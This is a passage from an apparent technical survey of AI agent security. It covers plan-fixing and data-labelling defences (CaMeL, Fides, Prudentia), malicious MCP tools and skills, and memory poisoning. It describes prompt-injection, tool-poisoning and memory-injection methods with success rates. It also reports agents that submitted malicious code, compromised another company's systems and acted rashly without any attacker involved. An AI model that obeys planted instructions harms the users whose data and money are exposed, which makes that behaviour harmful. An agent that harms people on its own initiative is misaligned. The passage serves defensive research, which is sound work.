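Resistance also depends on the task. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), the attack success rate against gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, was above 70% in seven of 21 scenarios and zero in three others. An operator therefore can't safely assume that a model's average rate applies to a particular deployment.

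### Writing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, reduces the need for the model to resist planted instructions. It works as follows:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
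3. If a step requires understanding text from outside, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no tools. The answer goes into a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks rules about where the data came from and who may read it.

The first three steps follow the dual LLM pattern, an earlier idea by the programmer Simon Willison. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL adds the fourth because an attacker can do harm without changing the plan. Suppose the plan is to send a report to an address found in an email. The attacker can't add a step, but might be able to change the address.

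In the documentation run, the program would fetch the issues, have the second model summarise them, and write the summary to a file. The request for cloud keys would reach only the second model, which can't open files or send anything, though the request could still spoil the summary.

CaMeL is less suited to tasks where the agent must read something before it can decide what to do. "Update the documentation to match" may be one of these, because the planner doesn't know which pages the issues affect. The planner can write branches in advance, and untrusted data may then determine which one runs, but the planner can't add a branch after reading the issues. When Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks, 5% of the office tasks depended on data in this way, compared with about 43% in banking and Slack.

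Peters-Gill and colleagues reran their attacks with each agent using CaMeL. The success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded against the other three models. The remaining successes all involved text passed from one agent to another, which CaMeL's original design does not cover. The rules in step 4 were off during these tests, so the improvement came entirely from fixing the plan in advance.

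On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models and 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models generally lost less, but five models are too few to establish a steady trend. CaMeL also requires developers to document the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planner writes code to process results it hasn't seen.

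CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o on a typical AgentDojo task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. The paper promotes its own filter, which uses less computation but doesn't offer CaMeL's guarantee about the plan.

### Labels that follow the data

Fides, a design from Microsoft that Costa and colleagues introduced, lets the agent change its plan after reading a result but restricts what it may do next. Every piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a list of people who may read it. Two main rules use these labels:

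- The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision.
- It may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

An operator can require both rules for a tool or only one. The difficulty is deciding how to label what the model writes. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input influenced a given sentence, so Fides assumes that all of them did. If $\ell$ is a label and $\sqcup$ means "combine, keeping the stricter part of each", then

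$$\ell_{\text{output}} = \ell_{\text{page}} \sqcup \ell_{\text{file}}.$$

An output made from an untrusted web page and a secret file is therefore both untrusted and secret. In a longer example, a developer shares some files with two colleagues, Ana and Ben:

| The agent reads | Label of that item | Label of whatever it writes next |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's request | Trusted, anyone may read | Trusted, anyone may read |
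| A public web page | Untrusted, anyone may read | Untrusted, anyone may read |
| A secret settings file | Trusted, developer, Ana and Ben | Untrusted, developer, Ana and Ben |
| A draft shared with Ana | Trusted, developer and Ana | Untrusted, developer and Ana |
| Private notes | Trusted, developer only | Untrusted, developer only |

Once the agent has read the web page, the first rule blocks consequential actions. Once it has read the private notes, the second rule stops it from sending Ana anything, even a sentence based entirely on the public page. Each read can only tighten the label, so after a few reads the agent can do very little, a problem known as label explosion.

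Fides delays the explosion by hiding untrusted results in variables, as CaMeL does. The planner can pass a variable to a tool without reading it. It can also open the variable and accept the stricter label, or ask an isolated model a question with only a few possible answers. For example, the planner needs only a yes or no to find out whether an email requests a meeting. An attacker can make that answer wrong but can't fit new instructions into it.

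*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests more precise ways to assign labels, such as removing one input and checking whether the agent's actions change. Tracking influence inside a model is still an open problem.

In tests with GPT-4o, AgentDojo's attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against Fides with its rules on. Costa and colleagues made two choices that made zero easier to reach. They marked as untrusted exactly the data fields that at least one AgentDojo attack used, whereas a real operator doesn't know in advance where an attack will arrive. They also excluded three successes that AgentDojo had counted, because they judged that the attacks had not broken the rules. The result is stronger evidence for the enforcement mechanism than for any particular set of labels and rules.

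The rules also blocked a lot of legitimate work. The table gives the share of tasks GPT-4o completed with nobody attacking.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | Fides with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

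Costa and colleagues emphasise that Fides completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than an ordinary agent under the same rules. A company that has no such rules would be more interested in the drop in task completion from 84.3% to 50.0%. Some of this loss comes from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

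### Controlled exceptions

An agent that can never act on outside information or release secrets is not much use, so information flow control allows two kinds of exception. Endorsement treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. Declassification releases selected secret information to someone who could not otherwise receive it.

Kolluri and colleagues built endorsement into Prudentia, a successor to Fides that gives the planner the rules so that it can avoid breaking them. In their example, an email lists ten jobs, each requiring a consequential tool call. Endorsement lets the user approve the email once instead of approving each of the ten calls, and the agent then carries out all the jobs.

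This saves effort but makes a single decision much more important. If the user overlooks a planted instruction in the email, the agent can act on it without further approval. Authenticating the sender helps only partly, because a signature shows where the message came from, but a trusted colleague may have copied the text from elsewhere.

Prudentia leaves out declassification. Kolluri and colleagues argue that whether to release private information depends too much on the situation, so the user should approve each disclosure separately. For instance, a developer's approval to send a password to a test server shouldn't let the agent include it in a later email.

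Kolluri and colleagues also object to the usual way of measuring how much defenses hinder agents. Comparisons typically pair a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected one that is allowed to act freely, even though many products ask for approval before consequential actions. They instead measured the share of tasks each agent could complete without any approval. With o3-mini, the ordinary agent completed 24.3%, Fides 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%.

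With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks with about 19 approvals in total, while Fides completed 75.7% with about 37. These are good results for teams that review every consequential action. They matter less for products that have replaced most approvals with an automatic classifier, as Claude Code has in its automatic mode. The tests also assumed that people would approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones, which is optimistic for someone who sees dozens of prompts a day.

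### Would robust models be enough?

Some developers may reasonably prefer to rely on the model. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 fixed attacks without CaMeL, and CaMeL lowered the two strongest models' scores on professional tasks by 13.4 points. If an agent only reads public pages and drafts text for a person to check, that drop in performance could easily matter more than an occasional successful injection.

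*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that training models to resist attacks can greatly reduce the attacks' success, but argues that the model should not be the only barrier. The weaker of its two reasons is that instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so the model may misjudge what the user has authorised. It is weaker because someone still has to translate the user's wishes into formal rules, and the paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to verify the translation.

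The other reason is that a model's behaviour can vary from run to run or with small changes in the input, and attackers can search for the changes that work. Adding a second model as a guard doesn't remove the problem, since an attacker can prepare text that gets past both. An attacker who plants text in a popular code repository may reach thousands of agents, so even a success rate of one in a thousand could be worthwhile. A rule that denies access to the keys doesn't have this weakness if it's correct and the agent can't bypass it.

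This second argument is convincing for agents that handle secrets or take irreversible actions. Model training is still worthwhile, because better models seem to lose less usefulness under CaMeL, and they protect the content that fixed plans and labels leave exposed, such as the summary in the documentation run.

CaMeL and Fides both assume that the user, the tools and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so their guarantees do not cover a poisoned tool description. Fides restricts the direct movement of secret data but not what an observer can infer from the order of the agent's actions. If a secret file determines whether the agent sends a message, the recipient learns something about the file even when the message contains none of it.

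### When nobody is attacking

Much of this research also assumes that an agent will do what its user intended as long as nobody attacks it. One of the Fides tests shows a small way this can fail. The user asked the agent to change a bank password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large payment, judged it suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description, which Fides had hidden in a variable. The agent broke no rule and the benchmark counted the task as a success, but for a real customer the payment might have been rent.

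More serious cases have occurred. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute later investigated this as an alignment failure. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal tests with some safeguards off. No outside attacker was directing the agents.

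Separating instructions from data helps little when the harmful idea comes from the model itself. CaMeL trusts its planning model, so if that model writes a harmful plan in response to an honest request, the interpreter will carry it out unless a rule on a tool call forbids it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* instead treats the model as untrusted and applies the same limits whether an attacker, a mistake or the model's own goals led to the action.

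## Whether tools and skills are what they say they are

CaMeL and Fides both accept tool descriptions without verifying them, as do most agents. In the documentation run, the model's only information about the GitHub tool server is the tool names, descriptions and parameters that the server sends. The developer may know little more, having picked the server from a public registry some time ago.

This trust depends on four assumptions:

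- The tool's description is accurate.
- The tool does only what it describes.
- The tool stays the same after the user approves it.
- Someone reviewed the tool before the registry listed it.

They matter at different points in a component's life.

| Step | What happens | What people take for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | An author uploads a skill or registers a tool server under a name | Someone reviewed it, and the name belongs to whoever it suggests |
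| Installation | The user picks a listing, and the host program saves a package or a web address | The listing matches the contents |
| Loading | The host puts the tool descriptions or the skill's text into the model's context | The description is accurate |
| Use | The tool's code runs, often with the user's credentials | The tool does only what it describes |
| Update | A new version arrives, or a remote server changes behind the same address | It is still what the user approved |

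Skills are especially hard to check when they are loaded. A skill is mostly instructions that the agent is supposed to follow, so separating instructions from data doesn't help much. With remote tool servers, updates are the harder problem, because the code runs on someone else's computer and the user has no copy to inspect.

### The fake Postmark server

In September 2025, a developer published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. It let agents send email through the email service Postmark, using code copied from Postmark's GitHub project. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. Postmark says it had no involvement with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident.

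The security company Koi found the change by reading the code after its monitoring system flagged unusual behaviour in the new version. Users had trusted a familiar name and 15 earlier versions that worked as described.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. If those dates are right, the fifteen legitimate versions spanned only two days, whereas Koi warns of tools that stay legitimate "for months" before becoming malicious.

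The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi guessed 300 organisations by assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, while The Hacker News gives 1,643 downloads in total. Lotfi and colleagues write that the package reached hundreds of organisations, which may well be Koi's guess repeated as fact.

### Malicious skills in OpenClaw's registry

ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw skills. Koi began auditing it in late January 2026 and disclosed a coordinated campaign on 1 February. *SkillSieve* (2026) reports that the audit found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, 335 of them from this campaign. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February a second security team had linked at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

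The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular skills and inflated their download counts and ratings. The skills stole API keys, SSH keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallet data from Mac and Windows computers. The number of skills the attackers published doesn't show how many people installed them.

Publishing a skill on ClawHub required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that ClawHub at first had no provenance signing, dependency audits or automated scanning. A listing was therefore not evidence that a skill had been reviewed.

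*Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that nobody could have distinguished the twelve accounts from honest newcomers in advance, because no skill marketplace ties a publication to a verified identity. Identity checks would make it harder to open new accounts after a ban. They would probably not have stopped the Postmark package, whose developer, according to Koi, used a real name and had a history of legitimate projects.

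### How agents respond to dishonest tools

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when a tool's description contains planted instructions. It has 1,348 test cases, based on 45 live MCP servers with 353 genuine tools. In each case, the agent sees a server's genuine tools plus one poisoned tool, and the user makes an ordinary request. The attack succeeds if the agent calls a genuine tool to do what the attacker wants. The poisoned tool never runs, so monitoring its behaviour would not reveal the attack.

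The average attack success rate across 20 model configurations was 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B without its reasoning mode to 72.8% for o1-mini. The most effective attacks changed one detail of a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, and succeeded 46.7% of the time. Even the model that refused most often did so in less than 3% of cases. When attacks failed, the model had usually ignored the planted text rather than recognised a threat.

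Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable. Their evidence is better for reasoning than for size. Averaged over four sizes of Qwen3, attacks succeeded 15% of the time with reasoning off and 44.5% with it on. But with reasoning on, the 14B model was less vulnerable than the 8B model, and the largest was less vulnerable than the 32B model.

MCPTox counts the calls a model requests, so it tests for agent compromise. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran the tools and checked whether the attack had changed the agent's workspace. Its 2,000 attack instances cover 12 types of attack: the five basic types shown in the table and seven combinations. The average success rate over ten models was 40.35%.

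| Deception | Average of ten models | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's description contains instructions | 20.2% | 66.9% | 48.9% |
| The tool asks for information it doesn't need | 76.5% | 93.8% | 98.8% |
| The tool's output poses as a message from the user | 45.7% | 46.9% | 0.3% |
| The tool returns a false error with instructions | 39.2% | 65.9% | 1.3% |
| An honest tool retrieves planted text | 20.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

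GPT-5 almost never fell for false errors or fake user messages, but it gave out unneeded information nearly every time. In the benchmark's published example, that information is the name of the language model, which is hardly sensitive. The 76.5% figure suggests that agents fill in whatever fields a tool lists, but it doesn't suggest that they would give out a password as readily.

The paper also claims that attacks specific to MCP work better than older ones such as planted text in retrieved data. The evidence is thin, because the retrieval rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests only about 20 cases per model.

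Zhang and colleagues tested one defence, a small classifier trained to spot risky tool interactions. It reduced the average attack success rate from 40.4% to 28.7%, but also reduced the share of user tasks completed from 56.5% to 48.9%. Blocking an unneeded field can make the whole call fail, so the agent can't finish the task.

Both benchmarks used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models resist fixed attacks much better, so the same attacks would probably succeed less often today. Neither benchmark measures how often users encounter deceptive tools.

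### How common dishonest tools are

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026, scanned the code of 14,353 and found no poisoned tool descriptions. Kraishan calculates that the true rate is at most about 0.03%, but the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 code repositories. Using that number as the sample size in the same formula raises the limit to about 0.09%. The scan looked for known patterns, so it could also have missed disguised instructions. Even so, crude poisoning seems to be rare in this registry.

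Ordinary security flaws are much more common. The scanner flagged 9.6% of servers for exposing a network service without authentication, or about 6.8% after Kraishan corrected for false alarms. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found 68 reportable vulnerabilities in tests of 414 internet-facing servers in July 2026. Of those servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a standard way to authorise access, though some may not need it if they offer only public data. An attacker who exploits a serious flaw can make even an accurately described tool do things its description doesn't cover.

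Published rates for skills vary widely because researchers count different things. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected skills from two registries that index public GitHub projects and searched them for suspicious patterns. They ran the 4,287 candidates in isolated containers with fake credentials and reviewed by hand the 762 that triggered an alarm. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) relies on ClawHub's warning labels. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared the three scanners whose results appear on ClawHub listings.

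| Source | Skills | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 in two other registries | Confirmed malicious behaviour | 0.16% (157) |
| Koi's audit | 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious | 11.9% (341) |
| *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* | 26,502 on ClawHub | Labelled suspicious or malicious | Over 30% |
| *SoK* | ClawHub | Malicious | 36.8% |
| Xiong and Zhang | 61,990 on ClawHub | Flagged by at least one scanner | 39.0% (24,148) |

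The 0.16% is a minimum, because Liu and colleagues did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern. The 39% is far too high an estimate of how many skills are malicious. The LLM-based scanner labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious.

The 36.8% figure is harder to explain. It may come from the February campaign, since its 1,184 skills would be 36.8% of about 3,200, slightly more than the number Koi audited. If so, it describes ClawHub at its worst and is not a sound estimate for the 65,175 listings the registry had by June.

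A few attackers can also produce most of the malicious skills. One accounted for 54.1% of the cases Liu and colleagues confirmed. The number of malicious skills therefore overstates the number of attackers, and removing one publisher can considerably change the share of a registry's skills that are malicious.

### Changes after approval

Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one. Of these, 51.1% changed their description, packages or web address, and 40.6% did so silently, meaning that their identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. Most silent changes were rewritten descriptions, which are usually harmless. More worryingly, 370 servers moved to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a migration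 from a takeover.

These percentages leave out servers with a single version. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) follows all entries in the same registry and reports that 11.9% changed within 30 days. About three-quarters of those with enough observations never changed during the 89-day study. At this rate, someone with ten typical servers would see roughly one changed entry a month, so it would be reasonable to ask users to approve changes.

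Neither study could detect changes to the tool definitions themselves, because the registry doesn't store them. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server that exploited trust in these definitions. It offered two harmless text tools, but after a client's third tool call it sent new descriptions instructing the agent to look for credentials and hide this from the user. On 10 August 2026, one GitHub account opened 23 pull requests on other people's projects, most of which would have connected those projects to the server. No project had merged any of them when Fogel checked.

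The server's code contained the malicious descriptions from the beginning. A reviewer who made only one or two test calls would have seen nothing wrong, and pinning the code to an approved version would have kept the malicious descriptions in place.

### What signatures, manifests and pins establish

Developers of ordinary software already have controls for much of this problem. Applied to a tool or skill, they would work as follows:

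1. The author writes a manifest that lists the component's tools, version and required permissions.
2. A build system turns the source code into a package and records which source and steps it used.
3. The author or build system signs a hash of the package, manifest and build record. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes.
4. The registry checks the signature and reviews the package before listing it.
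5. The user's host program checks the signature again, shows the permissions and stores the hash of what the user approves.
6. If the hash later changes, the host program withholds the component until the user approves the new version.

Two older projects, Sigstore and in-toto, supply steps 2 and 3. With Sigstore, a developer or build system proves its identity through an existing account, receives a certificate that lasts a few minutes, signs the package, and adds an entry to a public log. With in-toto, a project owner specifies which steps should produce a release and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of its inputs and outputs, so anyone can check that the chain is complete.

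A valid signature proves that a particular key or account signed exactly this file, but not that the file is safe. If the developer of the fake Postmark package had signed every version, both 1.0.15 and the malicious 1.0.16 would have passed the check. The signature would have helped only a user who knew which identity Postmark signs with and rejected all others. Build provenance can expose a package that doesn't match its public source, but if the malicious line is in the source, the record will be accurate and the package will still steal email.

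Declared permissions show more about what a component might do, but skill authors rarely provide them. Xiong and Zhang searched ClawHub skills for twelve kinds of privileged capability, such as running shell commands or reading credentials. Only 450 of the 153,986 matches came from a declared field, and the rest came from the skill's text. A declaration also prevents harm only if the host program enforces it and it is narrow enough to exclude the harmful action. The Postmark package, for example, could have copied every message without exceeding a general permission to send email, which an email tool needs.

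Pinning means accepting only the exact version a user approved. It would have kept existing users on the working version of the Postmark package, but anyone who installed 1.0.16 first would have pinned the malicious one. It also holds back security fixes until someone approves them. And pinning a package does nothing for a remote server, whose operator can change the code at any time. For those, Fogel recommends that the host program also store a hash of the tool definitions, $D$, and check before each use that

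$$H(D_{\text{now}}) = H(D_{\text{approved}}).$$

This would have caught the server that changed its descriptions after three calls, but it would not catch a remote server that changes what its code does without changing its descriptions.

### What registries check

As of late summer 2026, publishers faced only light requirements. The official MCP registry records each version's description, packages and remote addresses, but not its tool definitions. Kraishan describes signing, build provenance and automated malware review as largely absent from the ecosystem. MCP lets a server announce that its tools have changed, and a compatible host program can then reload them. The host program determines whether the user has to approve the change, and many never recheck, according to Lotfi and colleagues. MCP also doesn't notify installed clients when a server moves to another host.

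The two registries that Liu and colleagues studied had no central vetting in January 2026. ClawHub does more vetting than it did before the February campaign, and by June 99.5% of its listings had at least one automated review status. However, its three scanners disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked.

To find out which scanner was right, Xiong and Zhang had two reviewers judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The language-model scanner caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a closer look, VirusTotal caught 25%, and the scanner that searches code for known patterns caught 22%. The reviewers would also have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged, so a clean scan is weak evidence of safety. A reviewer's flag meant that a skill raised a concern worth human review, not that it was malicious. The sample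 came from 276 skills whose files still matched an archive from March, and newer skills may differ.

User ratings are not a reliable check either. On ClawHub, 78% of listings have no stars and no comments, and the February attackers showed that download counts and ratings are easy to inflate. In the MCP registry, Kraishan's scanner reported a high-severity problem in 7.5% of the most-starred tenth of servers, compared with 11.1% of all servers.

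Withdrawing a malicious component works well for future users but does much less for people who already have it. The registries removed all 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues reported. The Postmark package's developer deleted it from npm after Koi made contact, but Koi points out that installed copies kept working and copying emails. A public warning, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious release. It could protect existing users only if they or their software checked installed components against a list of such warnings.

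Kraishan proposes that the MCP registry store tool definitions with each version, publish the differences between versions in machine-readable form, and require fresh consent when a server moves to another host. Makers of host programs can already record the server's host and package hash at first use and warn the user when either changes, though this assumes the component was trustworthy when the user first installed it.

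## Whether stored memory can be trusted later

A host program can detect changes to an approved tool by checking it against a stored hash. Most agent memory can't be checked this way because the agent writes it during ordinary work, so there is no approved version to compare against. When the coding agent from the documentation run loads its saved notes next month, it will treat them as its own reliable knowledge, even if some of them came from a stranger's GitHub issue.

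### Kinds of memory and the life of an entry

Chu distinguishes four kinds of memory. The first two, the current conversation and a searchable temporary store, last for one session. Long-term memory keeps facts, preferences and records of past tasks indefinitely. Procedural memory holds learned ways of working, in prompt templates or in the model's weights, and is the hardest to inspect or correct.

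An entry in long-term memory can go through four stages, and the agent takes something different on trust at each:

- When the agent writes an entry, it assumes that the content deserves to be remembered and came from someone entitled to say it.
- When it reads entries back, it assumes that relevant ones are reliable. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, points out that retrieval ranks memories by similarity and never checks trust.
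- When it consolidates entries by merging or summarising them, it assumes that the summary is still accurate. In one experiment, stored notes sometimes expressed a user's claim more confidently than the user had.
- When it shares entries with other users or agents, they assume that the original writer was honest.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the memory process into six stages and includes deletion and rollback. Deleting an entry often doesn't remove everything the agent derived from it, though users tend to assume it does.

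### A refund six weeks later

Chu's hypothetical customer-support agent shows why delayed attacks are hard to see. The customer's attachment is a PDF receipt with hidden text.

| Time | What happens | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| First session | A customer reports a missing refund. The hidden text tells the agent to remember that one user's refunds above $500 need no verification | A routine ticket |
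| End of that session | The agent saves a summary that includes the false rule | A normal memory write |
| Next six weeks | The entry stays in memory | Nothing |
| Later session | A new refund request arrives, and the agent retrieves the entry as relevant background | A normal memory read |
| Same session | The agent approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund | A routine refund |

Neither session's log contains both the planting of the false rule and the payment. But a check on memory writes could reject the rule in the first session, and in the later one, ordinary software could require verification for every refund above $500, whatever the agent remembers. Chu's conclusion that this pattern defeats every defence that examines one session at a time is therefore too strong. An investigator would still need a record of which memory entry the agent retrieved, and which document it came from, to connect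 the payment to the receipt.

A vulnerability called SpAIware, which OpenAI has since fixed, had similar effects in a real product. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, an untrusted document or website could plant instructions in the long-term memory of ChatGPT's macOS app. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

The attack exploited the app's trust in a store meant to hold the user's own preferences. It also depended on the app being able to contact any server, with no restriction on where private conversations could go. Limiting the app to approved servers would probably have prevented the leak even with the bad entry still in memory.

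### What access the attacker needs

Published success rates for memory attacks are high, but some assume the attacker has a lot of access. AgentPoison, an influential attack from 2024, succeeded at least 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the entries poisoned, according to Lin and colleagues. The attacker needed to be able to write directly to the agent's memory or document collection, and the victim's request had to contain a chosen trigger. The result doesn't show how easily an outsider could get that access.

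*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that requires much less access. The attacker is an ordinary user whose queries lead the agent to write misleading records itself. The researchers tested MINJA on agents for medical records, online shopping and general questions, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The agent produced the intended malicious record for 98.2% of attack queries, and 76.8% of later queries about the victim led to the attacker's chosen reasoning, such as looking up the wrong patient.

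MINJA assumes that all users share one memory, so giving each user a separate memory would block the attack as tested. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could hijack the victim's account, but hijacking an account is harder than sending queries.

The memories were also small, and attack queries made up roughly a quarter of the distinct queries in the main tests. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one medical dataset but stayed at about 89% on the other and 98% for shopping.

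Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, used a document supplied by the attacker, such as a project's README file, to plant false records of successful past tasks, which agents tend to imitate. They tested DataInterpreter, an agent from the MetaGPT framework, with GPT-4o, and found that a few planted records could make up a large share of what it retrieved for harmless tasks. But the attack assumes that the agent runs code from the document. Someone who can get an agent to do that may be able to cause harm immediately, so memory mainly lets the attack's effects last.

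*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) makes more realistic assumptions for an agent that reads email or web pages. The attacker adds text to one tool result and does nothing more. The benchmark links AgentDojo tasks into 155 runs of up to 60 sessions and supports five memory systems. In runs that stayed within one domain, such as banking, GPT-5.6 Luna later carried out the attacker's goal at least once in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. After another model refined the planted text for each memory system, the range was 30% to 71%.

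Storing the text was usually easier than retrieving it. Graphiti, a system that stores memories as a graph of facts, kept some form of the unrefined text in 98% of runs but returned it for only a third of later tasks. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the text exactly, but its search returned only extracted facts that omitted the text.

The attack also weakened when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. The agent then carried out the attacker's goal in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with the Letta memory system. The 5.3% rate occurred with the Memora memory system, where the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs. The per-run rate matters more to a company whose agent works for months.

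### Screening entries by their content

None of Chen and colleagues' twelve systems protects memory integrity, but other defences do. The simplest check for suspicious content before the agent stores it.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) explains why this often fails. A planted entry can look just like a valid fact, policy or past experience and contain no command for a filter to find. In *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026), a content screen rejected none of 360 poisoned memories.

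More specific screens work better, but only where their designers know what to look for. Dong and colleagues' detection prompt for the medical agents flagged 131 of 135 attack queries on one dataset but none of the 135 on the shopping agent. A general prompt caught 53 of the shopping attacks, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on the first medical dataset.

### Recording where a memory came from

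A more promising approach is to record an entry's source and restrict what the entry can authorise. That record has to persist when the agent rewrites the entry. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes how an agent can "launder" a claim from a web page by summarising it into a note with no visible source. Louck's design ties an entry's authority to its origin and keeps a record of that origin through later summaries. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, similarly use records kept by the platform to determine what a memory may authorise, regardless of the memory's text.

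In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) tested how much of the protection comes from labels and how much from enforcement. Six models each acted as a back-office assistant for 60 sessions, handling details such as suppliers' bank accounts. Each model faced 150 planted items across five versions of the workload. The attacker controlled some of the documents but had no access to the memory.

With enforcement on, the software around the model worked as follows:

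1. It labelled the user's statements as trusted. It labelled anything the model wrote after reading an outside document in the same session as untrusted, and recorded the document.
2. It never merged trusted and untrusted entries, and deleted untrusted ones after 20 sessions.
3. If an action would use an untrusted value, it showed the user the value and its source and asked for confirmation.
4. It stored a confirmed value as the user's own statement.

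In the "labels only" tests, the model could see the labels but nothing enforced them, and the software could merge trusted entries with untrusted ones.

| Model | Planted items saved, no defence | Attack success, no defence | Labels only | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43% | 28% | 15% | 0% |
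| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Most of the difference between undefended models came from what they saved. Labels were nearly enough for four models, but an operator can't assume that a model, or its next version, will follow them. Under enforcement, the attacks that still succeeded on Llama all did so because the simulated user approved a bad value, which it did one time in ten. When it approved half of them, the attack success rate on Llama rose to 15%.

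The zeros are encouraging, but the planted texts were simple and were not tailored to the defence. The enforcement rules don't depend on wording, so a more sophisticated text shouldn't get past them directly, but it could still persuade a person to approve the wrong account.

### Separating learning from planted beliefs

A useful assistant should remember a supplier's new bank account when the supplier emails it, but a fraudster's email can look the same. Extra caution about what to save doesn't solve this, because it can also keep out legitimate details. In Motwani's tests, for example, outside documents supplied eight genuine payout accounts, and GPT-6 Luna didn't save any of them.

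Enforcement leaves the decision to the user, and Motwani measured how often that happens. With no attacker present, 15 legitimate outside facts each required one exchange with the user, spread over 105 requests:

$$\frac{15}{105} \approx 14\%.$$

With every model, the agent therefore completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user. How often it has to ask the user depends on how many new outside facts it needs, so an assistant that pays the same suppliers every month would ask less often over time.

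Labels without enforcement were more annoying for users of the cautious models. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku completed only 70% to 75% of requests unaided, because the software merged the user's answers with untrusted entries and labelled the result untrusted. The models then asked for the same details again.

Motwani's simulated user always knew the right answer when asked. A real user might find the answer in the same fraudulent email, and the system would then store the attacker's value as trusted.

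Ranking untrusted memories lower avoids these questions but can hide useful facts. In one setting that Karunanidhi studied, the penalty for an untrusted source was 0.245, while similarity to the request could add at most 0.45 to an entry's score. With these weights, an untrusted entry could hardly ever outrank a moderately relevant trusted one, even if it was the only entry with the right answer.

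### Checking memories against one another

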